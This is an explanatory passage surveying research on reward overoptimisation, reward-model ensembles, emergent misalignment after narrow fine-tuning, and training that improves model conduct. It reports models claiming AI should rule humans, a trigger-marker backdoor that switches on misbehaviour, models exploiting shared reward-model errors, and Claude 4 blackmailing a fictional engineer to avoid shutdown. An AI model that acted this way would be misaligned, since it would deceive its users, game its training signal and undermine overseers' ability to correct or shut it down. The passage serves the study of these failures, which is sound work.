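One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest learned score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. For this method, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues found that the true score, measured from its starting value, closely followed

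true score = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. For reinforcement learning, in which the language model itself learns from the scores, they fitted a similar curve, d(α − β ln d). In both cases the true score rises, reaches a peak and then falls, while the learned score goes on rising.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first formula gives these results.

| Answers to choose from | d | True score |
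|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 1 million | 3.58 | 0.38 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Larger reward models reached higher peaks. But someone who watched only the learned score would see steady progress throughout.

The decline is gradual on average, which is milder than the sudden jump to nonsensical answers that pessimists expect from a search. However, the curve averages over many questions, so individual answers could still go from good to useless in one step. The "true" score also came from another network, so any mistake both networks share would count as success.

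### Pools of reward models

One remedy is to use several reward models and trust an answer only if they all rate it highly. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), with a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues. When they chose the best of n answers, using the lowest score from any reward model, or subtracting a penalty when the models disagreed, practically eliminated the decline. Both methods also helped with reinforcement learning, but preventing the decline there took an additional penalty for moving too far from the original language model.

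*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reported less encouraging results. Its reward models were about equally accurate on familiar answers but often gave different scores to the answers that optimisation produced. Such differences are useful because they expose errors that only one model in a pool makes. Pools of models that were pretrained separately (pretraining is the long first stage of training on text) did better than pools whose members differed only in the final stage, and both did better than a single model.

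Neither removed the problem, because the members shared some errors. In one task, the members all tended to overrate answers written as lists, so the language model learned to write lists. The pool could not detect this error because its members did not disagree. This is the common-cause limit from the jury arithmetic, and a search makes the problem worse by selecting answers that all the members overrate.

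Later work improved the pools without removing this limit. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) averaged the weights of several reward models to make one. A language model trained with the combined model beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, and the decline came later. But if all the reward models prefer lists, averaging them can't remove that preference.

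### Narrow training, broad misconduct

In the cases so far, the model stayed fixed while its inputs, or the answers being compared, moved away from the training data. In the best-known failure of good conduct, the questions are ordinary but further training has changed the model's weights.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. They asked the trained model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers, including claims that AI should rule over humans, about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o almost never did. On a broader set of questions, the rate was about 6%. In later tests, the newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50% on the selected questions.

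In one control, models trained on secure code stayed well behaved, so further training on code wasn't enough to cause the misbehavior. In another, models trained on the same insecure code also stayed well behaved when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Since the code was identical, the models apparently generalized the intention that the examples implied.

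Later research connected this spread to shared internal features. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to compare a model's activity before and after such training. A few features had become more active, above all one that normally responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening that feature made an ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Training the misaligned model on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to restore it.

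Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) found further evidence in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They took a direction from one misaligned model and removed it from others trained on different harmful data, such as bad medical advice. This sharply reduced the other models' misconduct. Many kinds of bad behaviour thus seem to have a common cause in a shared part of the network.

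Whether the change is abrupt depends on what one varies. In a companion paper, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the same group found that the relevant direction formed over a short stretch of training, and that behaviour changed at about the same time. The OpenAI team mixed correct and incorrect examples and saw no misalignment until a sizeable share were incorrect. Both results suggest a threshold, but the misaligned GPT-4o still answered most questions normally, so the concept of good conduct didn't fail everywhere.

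Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the prompt. Fewer than one in a thousand of its answers were misaligned without the marker, but with it the model misbehaved more often than one trained on insecure code alone. Training had made this model fail abruptly when a few characters were added to the prompt, and tests without those characters would miss the failure.

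### Good training can spread too

The same shared structure should let good behaviour spread beyond the examples used to train it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The company had found that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all the safety training for those models had consisted of conversations without tools. It had worked well for conversations, but not when the model could act on its own.

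The team tested several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows the model's average rate of misbehavior across three tests, which gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusing similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
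| Refusing them with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last row is the best evidence of spread. In those examples the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, whereas in the tests the model has to act. The advice examples matched the results of the largest set of near-copies of the tests, using about 1/28 as much text. They also produced better results on a separate, broader assessment of behaviour.

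Good conduct didn't spread automatically, however. Before training, Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants the model to have. Without that step, the rate of misconduct was 19%. Training directly on imitations of the tests also had a limited effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved more often than later models in situations far from its training data.

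In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Neither resembles a test of conduct, yet the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Training can improve a language model's conduct even in situations far from the training examples, but a small change to the input can still weaken it. In one test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the unfamiliar name detached the model from the character its safety training had shaped, so it behaved more like the AI systems in science fiction.
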